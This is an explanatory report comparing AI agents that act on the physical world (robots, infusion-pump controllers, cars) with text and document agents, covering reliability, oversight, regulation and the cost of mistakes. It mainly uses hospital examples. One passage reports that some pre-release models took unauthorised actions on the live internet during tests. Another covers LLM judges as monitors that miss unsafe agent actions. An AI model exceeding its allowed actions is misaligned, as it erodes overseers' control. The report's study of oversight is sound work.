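# AI agents that act on the physical world and AI agents that work on text and documents: how reliability and oversight differ

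## What the two kinds of agent do and how each can fail

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by taking an action, checking the result and choosing the next action. A physical agent senses the world and moves or controls something in it, such as a car, a robot arm, a pump or a valve. A knowledge-work agent acts through software on text, code, records and messages. It might fix a bug, file an expense claim or answer a customer. The two kinds increasingly run on similar models, and people who study them disagree about which is harder to make reliable and oversee.

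Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe physical agents as combining the body of a classical factory robot, which has little autonomy, with the autonomy of a software agent. They add that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term used to set recent products apart from ordinary robotics.

### The two loops

A physical agent senses, estimates, decides, moves and then senses again. For example, a self-driving car's software has to work out from camera pixels that there is a cyclist ahead, how far away she is and where she will be in two seconds. The car brakes based on that estimate, and the next camera frames show the result. The cyclist keeps moving in the meantime, so a decision that was right when the computation began may be wrong by the time the brakes engage.

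A knowledge-work agent reads, decides what to do, sends a structured request to another program (a tool call) and reads the result. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of test tasks inside a patient-record system, the agent sends a GET request to read laboratory results, notes or current medications. It sends a POST request to create a medication order, a referral or a message to a patient. The system returns the record it has created, and the agent reads it before continuing. The chart mostly stays the same in the meantime, though a nurse or another program may edit it.

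Either kind of agent can fail at any step of its loop. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, lists eight errors for agents that work on patient records. An agent can act on the wrong patient's chart, get a dose wrong by a factor of ten, keep the number but swap the unit, ignore a laboratory result, skip a required laboratory check, cite a value that contradicts the chart, report an order it never placed, or pick a valid code for the wrong drug or test. An agent can also be misled by the result it reads. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, found that MedAgentBench, a widely used test environment, reports success for any order in a readable format, including orders that the actual record server rejects.

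*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reviews one kind of physical agent, machines that adjust blood-pressure drugs automatically. It sorts sensor problems into artefact, drift and delay. An artefact is a false spike, for instance when the patient moves. Drift is a slow bias that makes every reading wrong but still plausible. Delay means the controller responds to a state that has already passed. More sophisticated software does not necessarily help with these problems. When one team added a layer that reacted to the trend in blood pressure, using a noisy finger-cuff signal, the median error rose from 9.5% to 13.1%.

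Agents that act on the physical world can also fail when their hardware breaks, a problem that doesn't arise with the documents a text agent edits. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Infusion Pump Risk Reduction Strategies for Clinicians* lists damaged doors and latches and failed batteries alongside software defects.

### Where the AI model sits in a machine

Engineers usually build a physical agent in layers, and an AI model can handle one or more of them. For example, a neural network might handle only perception, turning camera images into a list of objects and their positions, while conventional code does the rest. If the network misses a pedestrian, that code can work correctly and still plan a route that hits her.

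In the planning layer, a language model turns an instruction such as "put the shopping away" into a sequence of steps, and conventional controllers carry out each one. Errors in this layer tend to be failures of common sense. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that fails to work out that a full glass of milk will not stay on a tilted table. A robot can make this mistake even if its arm places the glass precisely.

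A vision-language-action model handles more of the process itself, turning camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. A language model predicts the next token, a small chunk of text. In a vision-language-action model, some tokens stand for movements, such as shifting the gripper slightly to the left, and software converts them into motor commands. This lets a robot use what the model learned from text and images, but there may be no written plan for a person or a program to inspect before the robot moves. If the model mistakes one object for another, it can immediately produce a plausible but dangerous movement.

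Developers can still add ordinary engineering safeguards around the model, such as caps on speed and force. These caps limit how hard the arm can hit someone, but the arm can stay within them and still put the wrong thing in the wrong place.

### Reliability, safety, assurance and oversight

People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing, and a system can have one without the others.

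Reliability is how consistently a system does the right thing under stated conditions. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran two small models five times on the same patients and tasks and compared the orders they placed. With the larger model, at a setting that adds considerable randomness to its output, 43 tasks led to an order in at least one run, and in all 43 the set of orders differed between runs. In 26 of them, the agent placed an order on some runs and none on others. With the randomness turned nearly off, differences in drug, dose or recorded value disappeared, but 11 of 21 tasks still varied in some way, such as where the agent sent the order. These were compressed models that a hospital could run on its own hardware, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems. The experiment does show that an agent can behave differently on identical inputs while its test score stays the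 same.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and a reliable system can still be unsafe. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, describes a mobile robot that its developers have validated for a mapped warehouse aisle with the expected lighting, floors and traffic. If the robot is sent to a loading dock, it may run into someone even though every part works as designed. The dock is outside its operating domain, which is the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. Safety also depends on severity, meaning how bad an error's consequences are rather than how often it happens. Ghafouri rates a tenfold overdose at the highest of four levels of potential harm and a tenfold underdose one level lower, although no clinician has reviewed those ratings.

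Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into the body at a programmed rate, show why regulators want it. From 2005 through 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 adverse event reports about the pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. In its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), the agency set out to require more design and engineering evidence before sale, and recommended tests specific to the place of use, whether hospital or home. This evidence would help the agency judge which pumps were safe, though it would not in itself make a pump safer.

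Oversight is the ability of people, or systems they set up, to see what an agent does and to correct or stop it. Healthcare Dive reported that Epic, which has the largest share of the US market for hospital records, requires clinicians to review the orders its AI suggests before anyone places them. This requirement doesn't ensure that clinicians read the orders closely.

### One wrong dose, two routes

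Both kinds of agent can work on the same hospital ward. A text agent can draft medication orders. Oracle (2026) sells one in the United States that listens to an appointment and drafts orders for prescriptions, laboratory tests and follow-up visits for the physician to approve. A physical agent can be a controller that reads a patient's blood pressure and sets the rate of an infusion pump.

Take the drafting agent. A patient needs 40 units of potassium through a drip, and the agent writes 400. The error now has to get past several checks:

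- An automated check on the draft. Ghafouri planted 416 errors in agents' work and asked six language models to act as judges. The score was the share of faulty runs a judge flagged minus the share of their correct twins it flagged. Shown only the agent's final answer, the judges scored about zero on errors that left the answer unchanged, and they also flagged 56% of the correct runs. Shown every step, they reached 0.75. Adding a rule-based checker with access to the full record brought detection to 97%. The only judge to miss dangerous overdoses was MedGemma, the one tuned for medicine, but the set held just nine dose errors of the highest severity.
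- The physician who approves the order.
- The pharmacist who verifies it. This check may itself lean on AI: HLTH (2026) describes an agent at Advocate Health, a US hospital group, that summarises the chart for pharmacists. If the summary leaves out the potassium result, the pharmacist starts from a worse position.
- The nurse at the bedside, who scans the drug and the patient's wristband. The scan compares the bag with the order, so it catches the wrong bag and lets a wrong order through.
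- The pump. A "smart" pump holds a library of dose limits. A hard limit forces the nurse to reprogram the pump or abandon the library's protection, while a soft limit produces a warning that the nurse can dismiss.

The last check is weaker than it looks if the limit is soft. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, examined 13.7 million infusions from 2014 to 2020 and found that staff overrode 96.4% of the alerts they were able to override. Many of those alerts probably concerned deliberate dose changes. Hard limits accounted for 68% of the occasions on which an alert led someone to reprogram the pump. (The researchers work for Baxter, which makes pumps.)

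Older evidence suggests that early checks catch most of the medication errors that get caught. *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995) followed 4,031 admissions to two hospitals, where people wrote all the orders. Trained staff intercepted only 48% of the errors that arose at ordering and none of those that arose when someone gave the drug. Barcode scanning and smart pumps have since improved checks at the bedside, so some of those later errors are probably caught now.

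Now the controller. It gives norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and takes its readings from a catheter in an artery. In major surgery and intensive care, such controllers normally use a formula with three terms:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the gap between the target pressure and the measured one, $u$ is the adjustment to the infusion rate, and engineers choose the three constants $K$. The first term responds to the current gap, the second to the gap accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. If the pump reaches its maximum rate, the second term can keep growing, and the controller may continue infusing the drug after the pressure has recovered. Designers add limits to prevent this problem, which is called windup.

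Suppose that the pressure transducer, which has to sit level with the patient's heart, slips upwards on its pole. Every reading is now too low by the same amount, and the controller raises the dose to correct a shortfall that does not exist. The signal filter could catch the error first, but it checks for impossible values and sudden jumps, and these readings are steady and plausible. Next, limits on the size and speed of dose changes can contain the overdose without revealing it. The pump may also have a hard limit. If this limit works independently of the controller, it acts as a safety function, meaning a separate mechanism that detects danger and forces a safe response, but a dose within the limit could still be too high for this patient. Finally, the anaesthetist might notice that a cuff on the arm gives a different reading. The controller's display would not help much. Felippe and colleagues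 warn that drift can cause persistent over-treatment while the curve looks smooth.

No one approves each dose on this route. The review estimates that the fastest systems take 10 to 30 seconds from a change in pressure to an effect on the patient, which is hard to reconcile with the three to five minutes it gives for a change in norepinephrine to act. Some designs do require a clinician to confirm each change, but this brings back the delay that the machine was meant to remove. Clinicians adjusting the drug by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond to a fall in pressure. Removing the person from each decision has reduced low blood pressure, which occurred at rates below 2% in the studies of three-term controllers that the review cites, compared with 12% to 26% under manual control.

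These controllers follow rules that engineers wrote, and a learned model would be harder to analyse. Specialists still discuss AI inside infusion pumps as a prospect, as the title of *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* suggests. The pump is therefore poor evidence of how an AI model would behave inside a physical loop, although it is a good example of how such a loop behaves.

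### Cases in between

A hospital can join the two routes. Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023), in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, describe pumps that take their settings directly from the electronic order, an arrangement that they say US hospitals have implemented poorly. It removes keying errors, which can be serious. The FDA once described a pump fault called "key bounce", in which the pump sometimes registered a single zero as two. But if a knowledge-work agent drafted an order for ten times too much potassium, the pump would receive that error as a setting, with only one approval between the agent's draft and the pump's motor.

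Other text agents produce output that a person then acts on. In Utah, an agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and a pharmacist acts on the result. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In the first five months, the reviewers agreed with 91% of the renewals that the agent recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, but they were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the state's experiment had grown to include pilots from three more companies by October 2026.

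Software that advises a surgeon is harder to classify. It may highlight a structure on a screen or suggest where to position an instrument, but the surgeon makes the cut. Exponent treats this as assistance because the clinician still makes the main decisions, and says that a system that started or carried out clinical actions itself would need different validation and a different fallback plan. Under the definitions used here, the software is not a physical agent because it moves nothing. However, the surgeon may have only seconds to question what is on the screen, and a wrong position there can lead to a cut in the wrong place, so any comparison of the two kinds of agent should include injuries linked to surgical navigation.

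A planned system would sit even closer to the middle. The US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, is funding work on an agent that would monitor heart patients' wearable devices and adjust their medication around the clock, according to Tech Times' *ARPA-H Funds First FDA-Authorized AI Agent to Manage Heart Care* (2026). No such agent had FDA authorisation when the programme began. It would monitor the patient's body continuously, as the pump controller does, but would act on it by changing a prescription.

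## Three views of what separates them

Suppose that ARPA-H's planned heart agent came in two versions, one that changes the patient's prescription and one that drives an implanted pump. People who study AI agents would disagree about which is harder to make reliable and to oversee. Some would say the pump version, because nobody can pause or undo what happens inside a body. Others would say the prescription version, because engineers and regulators have decades of practice with pumps and very little with software that acts on its own. A third group would say the difficulty depends much more on how fast the drug acts, whether a wrong dose wears off and who would notice it than on which version gave it.

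We call these the physics view, the protection view and the consequences view. Many writers draw on more than one. Zhu and Cai (2026), for example, offer arguments for all three in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review that ranges from web browsing to robots and automated laboratories.

### The physics view: acting in the world is a different problem

People built the environment that a knowledge-work agent works in, so they can also copy, freeze and restore it. If an agent has to correct 10,000 customer addresses, for example, a developer can run it on a copy of the database, list every change it makes, hold those changes until a manager approves them, and restore last night's backup if a problem turns up later. The copy contains the same data as the original, so the trial shows exactly how the changes will affect the original.

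A robot that empties a dishwasher has no such copy to practise on. Developers can simulate the kitchen, but they have to estimate how slippery a wet plate is, and they may not think to include a child running in. Holders of the physics view argue that each safeguard developers rely on in software has a physical counterpart, but one that provides an estimate instead of a guarantee.

| Safeguard | In software | In the world |
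|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | An exact copy of the files or database | A simulator that approximates friction, light and people |
| Trial run | A list of the changes the agent would make | A prediction of how objects will move |
| Log | A record of each request and its result | A record of what the sensors reported, which may differ from what happened |
| Pause | The program waits until someone approves | A falling plate keeps falling |
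| Rollback | Someone restores the saved version | Someone buys another plate |

Sensor drift causes some of the uncertainty. Zhu and Cai point out that motors also respond late and that materials spill, bend and wear out. Two machines of the same model may need different movements to carry out the same instruction safely.

For oversight, the biggest loss with physical agents is probably the ability to pause an action until a person can review it. A program can hold an email for an hour while its owner is in a meeting. When a car approaches a pedestrian, its speed and distance limit the time left to prevent a collision, so the safeguards must already be in place and work without asking anyone.

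### Safe movement and safe decisions

Robot engineers could object that they have kept people safe around powerful machines for decades without any of these software safeguards. The reply from the physics view is that safe movement differs from safe decisions. Safe movement means the machine doesn't hit anyone, crush anything or exceed its speed and force limits, while a safe decision is one that was right for the situation.

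Engineers have good tools for safe movement. One that Perlo and colleagues mention is the control barrier function. Engineers pick a quantity $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe, such as the distance between its arm and the nearest person minus a minimum gap. They then permit only those movements that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that they choose. The arm may approach the person, but only at a speed proportional to the margin that remains. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the arm may close in at 1 metre per second when the margin is 50 centimetres and at 0.2 metres per second when the margin is 10 centimetres. It has to stop approaching when the margin reaches zero. A small program can check every command from the AI model against this rule and alter any command that breaks it. The program doesn't need to know what task the robot is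 doing.

It does need the person's location, which again depends on sensors. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to write a similar rule for decisions. A robot that gently sets a soft toy on a hot stove passes every check on speed and force. To catch the mistake, a checking program would have to recognise the toy and the stove, detect that the stove is hot and predict what heat will do to the fabric, which is roughly what the model has just failed to do.

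Some decisions depend on facts that no sensor measures. Chest compressions can break a patient's ribs during resuscitation, but the same force would be an assault if the person's heart were beating normally. A robot would need to know the purpose of the action and what would happen without it.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that existing robot safety standards deal only with harm that follows immediately from an impact. Their examples of what this leaves out include a robot that hands a knife to a toddler and an automated laboratory that makes and releases a dangerous compound. (The three are launching a lab for this kind of research, Convergent Robotics, so they have an interest in how much work remains.)

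The argument is that a robot run by a general AI model needs new safeguards because existing ones don't fully cover it. Software safeguards depend on guarantees that don't hold in the physical world, and the safeguards engineers use for machines cover movement but leave decisions largely unguarded.

### Gaps in policy, objections and what would weaken the view

Perlo and colleagues find a similar gap in the law. They say the rules for industrial robots, cars and drones cover parts of the problem, but no regulator has a process for certifying a robot that moves between homes, shops and schools. The laboratories that test consumer products now check things like materials and locking mechanisms, and Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect them to evaluate an AI model. They add that few benchmarks for robot safety exist and that no law requires anyone to use them.

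The rules on monitoring robots after sale are also unclear. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires data about a machine's safety-related decisions to be kept for a year, while the EU AI Act requires at least six months. The Machinery Regulation also requires that people be able to correct a machine at all times, but it does not specify whether this means steering the machine in real time or sending it a new version of the model, or who should monitor it.

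Alt and colleagues answer several objections to the physics view:

- Existing standards are strict enough. They reply that the standards work largely by keeping people away. Most jobs that involve contact with objects currently need a safety fence or similar equipment, which rules out the close cooperation that makes a general-purpose robot attractive in the first place.
- Self-driving cars show that the problem is solvable. A car's safety centres on avoiding contact, they reply, while most physical work requires it. A household robot also has many more possible tasks and movements than a car, so its developers have a harder time specifying what safe behaviour is.
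- Customers won't buy unsafe robots. Alt and colleagues note that employers have adopted technologies that severely harmed large numbers of workers before regulators caught up. They also cite IS-Bench, a test in which making models reason about safety made them safer but substantially less capable. If that trade-off is common, companies will feel pressure in the wrong direction.

Pressure from customers will probably fix frequent failures, because few people will keep a robot that drops a plate every day. But it does much less about a robot that does well in every test and then causes harm in a situation nobody tried. This is partly why some researchers want a separate field. Alt and colleagues support the new Physical AI Safety Institute, whose founders describe the problem as important, neglected and tractable and want to train more people to work on it.

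Holders of the physics view accept that certain findings would undercut it:

- Safety training inside the model holds up in the field, in unfamiliar conditions and under attack. A separate layer that checks the model's actions would then matter less.
- A simulator's verdict on safety reliably matches what happens on real hardware. Testing a robot would then be an ordinary benchmarking problem.
- Engineers find an accepted way to certify learned controllers by their probability of dangerous failure, as they already do for conventional safety systems.
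- Robots perceive their surroundings well enough that existing tools for studying groups of software agents also work for groups of robots.
- Models learn to judge cases like the chest compressions correctly from what they see, without anyone telling them the purpose.

The finding about simulators would probably weaken the view most, because so much of it depends on the claim that nobody can rehearse physical actions faithfully.

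### The protection view: physical agents are better guarded

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out many of this view's premises in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to resemble earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread over decades and stayed under human control. They don't rank physical agents against knowledge-work agents, so the last two steps of this argument are a reconstruction:

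1. Most physical agents do a bounded task in a stated place.
2. Engineers know how to build safety functions that work when the main controller fails.
3. Regulators can refuse or withdraw permission to operate.
4. Accidents are visible, and investigators can usually trace them to a product.
5. Knowledge-work agents have broad access, act quickly, cost almost nothing to copy and face few checks before release.
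6. So people can have more justified confidence in a physical agent, and more control over it, than in a knowledge-work agent that could do comparable harm.

Cars illustrate the claim about boundaries most clearly because, as Perlo and colleagues observe, they usually stay on roads. The Machinery Regulation forbids a machine to act outside its defined task and movement space. An agent with a web browser and an employee's passwords has no comparable limits unless someone sets them. Zhu and Cai suggest that a system running a laboratory may be more trustworthy than an agent whose work looks less dangerous. In their example, the laboratory system can run only approved procedures and has interlocks that block unsafe operations, while the other agent has unrestricted access to the network and credentials.

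Zhu and Cai also cite an August 2026 report from Anthropic that some of its pre-release models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests. They could do this because the test environments were connected to the internet, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by mistake. Anthropic was running the models without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use. But a robot arm can't leave its cell through a network connection left open by mistake.

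Narayanan and Kapoor draw their safety functions from system safety, a branch of engineering concerned with accidents in complex systems. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops it when a reading passes a threshold. Their example of a process too fast for people is a nuclear reactor, where engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and people keep control of the plant as a whole. This directly addresses the problem of deadlines raised in the physics view, because a simple, well-tested mechanism can act when nobody can step in quickly enough.

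*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats aviation, nuclear power and the car industry as the standard that knowledge-work agents have yet to meet. Narayanan is also an author, so the two works are not independent. US aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor might fail. Developers of knowledge-work agents mostly report the average share of tasks an agent completes, a measure in which a formatting mistake and a deleted database count as the same kind of failure.

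Rabanser and colleagues borrow four questions from these industries. Does the agent behave the same way on repeated runs? Does it cope with faults and with rewording of its instructions? Can it tell when it is likely to fail? How much harm do its failures do? For harm, they use a standard formula from risk analysis:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E(\text{severity} \mid \text{violation})$$

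A violation is a breach of a set rule, such as charging the wrong amount, and its severity runs from 0.25 (low) to 1 (high). An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a high-severity one in 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare, severe harm. But as the example shows, the safety score itself can fail to distinguish such harm from more frequent minor violations. On the other three questions, they found only small gains over 24 months of new models.

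The comparison supports only the claim that when an AI model goes into a plane or a nuclear plant, people already know what evidence to demand and someone has the authority to demand it. It doesn't show that robots run by AI models meet aviation's standards, because engineers achieved the safety records of planes and reactors with software whose behaviour they could specify in advance.

The next premise is that regulators have authority over agents that act on the physical world. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible while its car drives itself, and UK drones must be able to return safely to the ground if they lose contact. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four self-driving companies and find that the safer ones did better in the market. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads the field, while Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell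 its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Four companies are too few to establish that safety caused success, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe it did. But the threat of losing a licence was real for these companies, and few developers of office agents hold a licence that a regulator could take away.

European law shows the contrast, with some complications. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most of the EU AI Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its intended use falls into one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A general office agent may fit neither description. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would narrow this gap by treating general-purpose systems as high-risk unless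 the provider clearly rules out high-risk uses in all its documents. A bare disclaimer would not be enough. The EU has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay affects AI in machines too, but separate product-safety law also covers machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the visibility of failures in transport and social media. When a car crashes, investigators can usually tell whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers argue for years, however, about whether a recommendation algorithm has harmed teenagers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The obvious extension of their argument is that physical agents will resemble transport and knowledge-work agents will resemble social media, but they don't say this.

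They would probably disagree with part of this extension. They think that organisations adopt AI slowly even where safety isn't at stake, and they list controls that work well in software, such as giving each program only the access it needs and making its actions reversible. They also describe booking travel and customer service as far less consequential than driving. Someone who holds the protection view can agree with that. On this view, people built such strong protections around vehicles and reactors because errors there are so harmful, and those protections now cover the AI as well.

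The dispute with the physics view is mostly about whether the protections will last. Fences, fixed routes and defined tasks make today's robots easy to assure. A humanoid robot that can do any chore in any home would lack most of them. The protection view describes robots well if they stay in bounded settings for the next decade, but it will soon be out of date if general-purpose robots spread quickly.

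### The consequences view: look at the action

Rabanser and colleagues also recommend requiring more reliability from agents with more autonomy. A coding assistant that fails one time in ten can be useful if a programmer reviews its work, but unacceptable if it runs alone. This advice applies whether or not the agent acts on the physical world. People who hold the consequences view go further and sort actions by whether anyone can undo them, how fast their effects arrive and who bears those effects.

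An error by a physical agent can be easier to reverse than an error by a text agent. If a warehouse robot puts a box on the wrong shelf, a worker can move it the next day. If a clinic's agent emails a patient's HIV result to the wrong address, nobody can make the recipient forget it. The misplaced box also takes longer to cause harm, and it affects only the company that chose to use the robot, whereas the patient had no say in whether the clinic used an agent.

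Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that the most important boundary for AI lies within digital work. Sorting spam and publishing a judge's sentence are both digital tasks, but a wrong sentence has consequences that a later correction can't fully reverse. A single keystroke can execute a $500 million trade. Li adds that some of this work will resist automation however good the models become, because it depends on relationships, contested values and personal responsibility. The consequences view doesn't depend on this stronger claim. Li leaves physical tasks aside and accepts that they have barriers of their own, so the paper supports the point that software actions can be irreversible, but not that the medium is unimportant.

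Li's reasoning comes from economics. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice is irreversible and its results are uncertain, keeping it open has a value of its own, because the decision-maker may learn something before deciding. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later compared such choices to financial options, because committing uses up the option to wait.

A simple case shows how this applies to an agent. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent's planned action is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is wrong and $c$ the cost of a check that would catch the error. Checking first is worthwhile if

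$$qL > c$$

Suppose an agent is about to make a payment, the chance of a wrong recipient is 2%, and a check costs $5. If the payment is final and an error would lose $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000, so someone should check. If the bank can recall the payment for a $30 fee, the expected loss is 60 cents, so the agent can go ahead without a check. The agent, the error rate and the medium are the same in both cases, but the right amount of oversight changes because the payment can be recalled. The same calculation applies to a robot about to place a box or cut a pipe.

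Li overstates the case in concluding that AI systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early. A system that considers what it could learn by waiting will count that as a reason to wait. The bias arises when designers have the system treat each decision as a one-off, which is a common but avoidable simplification.

Technical writers have begun to turn this reasoning into rules for agents:

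- *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action, all of them digital. Drafting a memo for a person is fully reversible, notifying a customer is hard to reverse, and filing a suspicious-activity report is irreversible and has legal effect. Creating further agents gets a label of its own, "amplifying".
- *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging whether an action is reversible by its consequences and not by the command. Restoring a file on a developer's computer doesn't retract a version that customers have already downloaded. The harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should need beforehand. People who never chose to use the agent should also have a way to find the action that affected them and dispute it.
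- *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes five classes of reversibility, with the warning that they don't replace judgements about severity or about whether the agent had permission to act.

Reversibility is easy to overrate. A hospital can restart a ventilator that an agent has switched off, but the patient may die in the meantime.

Lawyers have reached a similar position. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Its internal design matters much less, since most agents share the same one. A customer-service agent that answers questions and issues refunds mainly has to follow rules on transparency and personal data. If the same agent feeds into decisions about credit or insurance, it becomes high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants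 is high-risk from the start, even though it works only with records. Nannini and colleagues also want real-time oversight of irreversible actions, because a later review can't prevent them. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that an off switch or a rollback may not help after such an action.

However, whether an agent acts on the physical world or works on text can matter legally. Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be classified as high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine, regardless of what any particular action would do.

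For Zhu and Cai, the important step for a web agent is "from resettable state with enumerable stakeholders to live state", where effects spread beyond the test. A copy of a shopping site behaves like the original until a real customer relies on an order. This also weakens the physics view's claim that software offers guarantees. The developer with 10,000 addresses can copy and restore the database exactly, but cannot recall letters already sent to the wrong houses.

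One good reply from holders of the physics view is that physical actions are irreversible and fast more often than digital ones, so the medium remains a useful warning sign even if it isn't the underlying cause. Its usefulness depends on how strongly the medium correlates with irreversibility and speed.

The other reply is that actions can be hard to sort. To apply a rule about irreversible actions, someone has to know which actions are irreversible. In software, a developer can usually label each tool once, marking sending an email as hard to undo and saving a draft as easy. For a robot putting down a glass, the label depends on whether the robot notices that the table is tilted, and its perception may be wrong. Sorting by consequences therefore works best for agents that already have clearly defined tools, and less well for the robots that proponents of the physics view worry about most.

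### The questions on which the views part

Part of the disagreement comes from people having different agents in mind. Physics-view arguments tend to feature a general-purpose robot in a home. Protection-view arguments feature a car, a plane or a reactor with a regulator behind it. The consequences view looks strongest for an agent in a bank, a court or a hospital office. Each may be right about its own example. They still make different predictions about agents in general, on six questions:

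- What does a mistake cost? Holders of the physics view expect the worst common errors to be physical, because a moving machine can injure someone at once. Holders of the protection view expect physical errors to stay local and visible, while a software error can spread through thousands of accounts before anyone notices. On the consequences view, costs vary more within each kind of agent than between the two.
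- What can testing show before an agent is put to work? If the physics view is right, results from a simulator are weak evidence about a real robot. The protection view implies that a bounded task and a long operating record can give more assurance than any test of an open-ended office agent. The consequences view puts the limit elsewhere, at the point where other people's reactions start to matter, which a copy of a website can't reproduce either.
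- Can a person watch and step in? Physics sets deadlines that people often can't meet. The protection view's answer is a fast automatic mechanism with people supervising the whole. Holders of the consequences view would add that some software actions also finish before anyone can react, so the time available matters more than the type of agent.
- Does a safe stop exist? An office agent can usually halt where it is, but a drone that halts in the air falls. Engineers on the protection side would say that they design a safe state into each machine. A consequences-minded reviewer would ask what a half-finished task leaves behind, including in software.
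- What can people undo or make good afterwards? This is the sharpest split. The physics view treats rollback as a real advantage of software, and the consequences view treats it as an advantage only until someone outside has seen or relied on the result. The protection view puts more weight on recalls, insurance and known procedures for compensating people who get hurt.
- How quickly can people correct the same fault in every copy of an agent? Robots that share a model share its faults, and fixing them may mean visiting warehouses and homes. On the other hand, a regulator can identify the operator of a fleet of vehicles and ground it, while copies of a knowledge-work agent may be running in places that nobody has listed. For the consequences view, what counts is how much irreversible harm the faulty copies do before the correction reaches them.

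## What a mistake costs

On the physics view, agents that act on the physical world make the most expensive common mistakes. On the protection view, agents that work on text and documents do. On the consequences view, knowing which kind of agent made a mistake helps little in estimating its cost.

To compare a wrong invoice with a broken arm, risk analysts can use expected loss per task. This is what an agent's mistakes cost on average, spread over every task it does, including the ones that go well:

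$$\text{expected loss per task} = p \times m \times S$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the agent makes an error, $m$ is the chance that nothing catches the error before it takes effect, and $S$ is severity, the average cost of the errors that get through.

Suppose a billing agent errs once in 100 tasks. Checks catch 90% of its errors, and each error they miss costs $200, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × $200, or $0.20 a task. Now suppose a robot errs only once in 10,000 tasks, but nothing catches its errors and each one costs $500,000. Its expected loss is $50 a task, 250 times the billing agent's, even though it errs a hundredth as often.

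To match the billing agent through fewer errors alone, the robot could err only once in 2.5 million tasks. A safety function that caught 99.6% of its errors would have the same effect. Engineers could also combine measures by cutting errors to a tenth, catching 90% of the rest, and slowing the arm enough to reduce the average cost of an injury to $200,000.

The loss per day also depends on volume. If the billing agent processes 250 invoices in the time the robot takes to do one job, the two lose the same amount per day. An average can also hide rare disasters. Suppose that one in every 1,000 billing errors that get through costs $1 million, perhaps because the invoice exposes a customer's medical history to a newspaper. The expected loss rises from $0.20 to about $1.20 a task, and most of it comes from something that happens once in a million tasks. A company could run the agent for years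 without seeing this happen and believe that its errors cost $200 each.

Nobody has good real-world values for all three terms, for either kind of agent. The existing records of particular mistakes are mostly evidence about severity.

### Injuries in surgery and on the road

If the allegations are right, the most serious recent cases come from the operating room. TruDi is a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It only advises, so it isn't a physical agent, but its errors can lead to injuries. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi would use machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

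Reuters examined the device's record in a February 2026 investigation, also published by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where TruDi allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain through the nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull.

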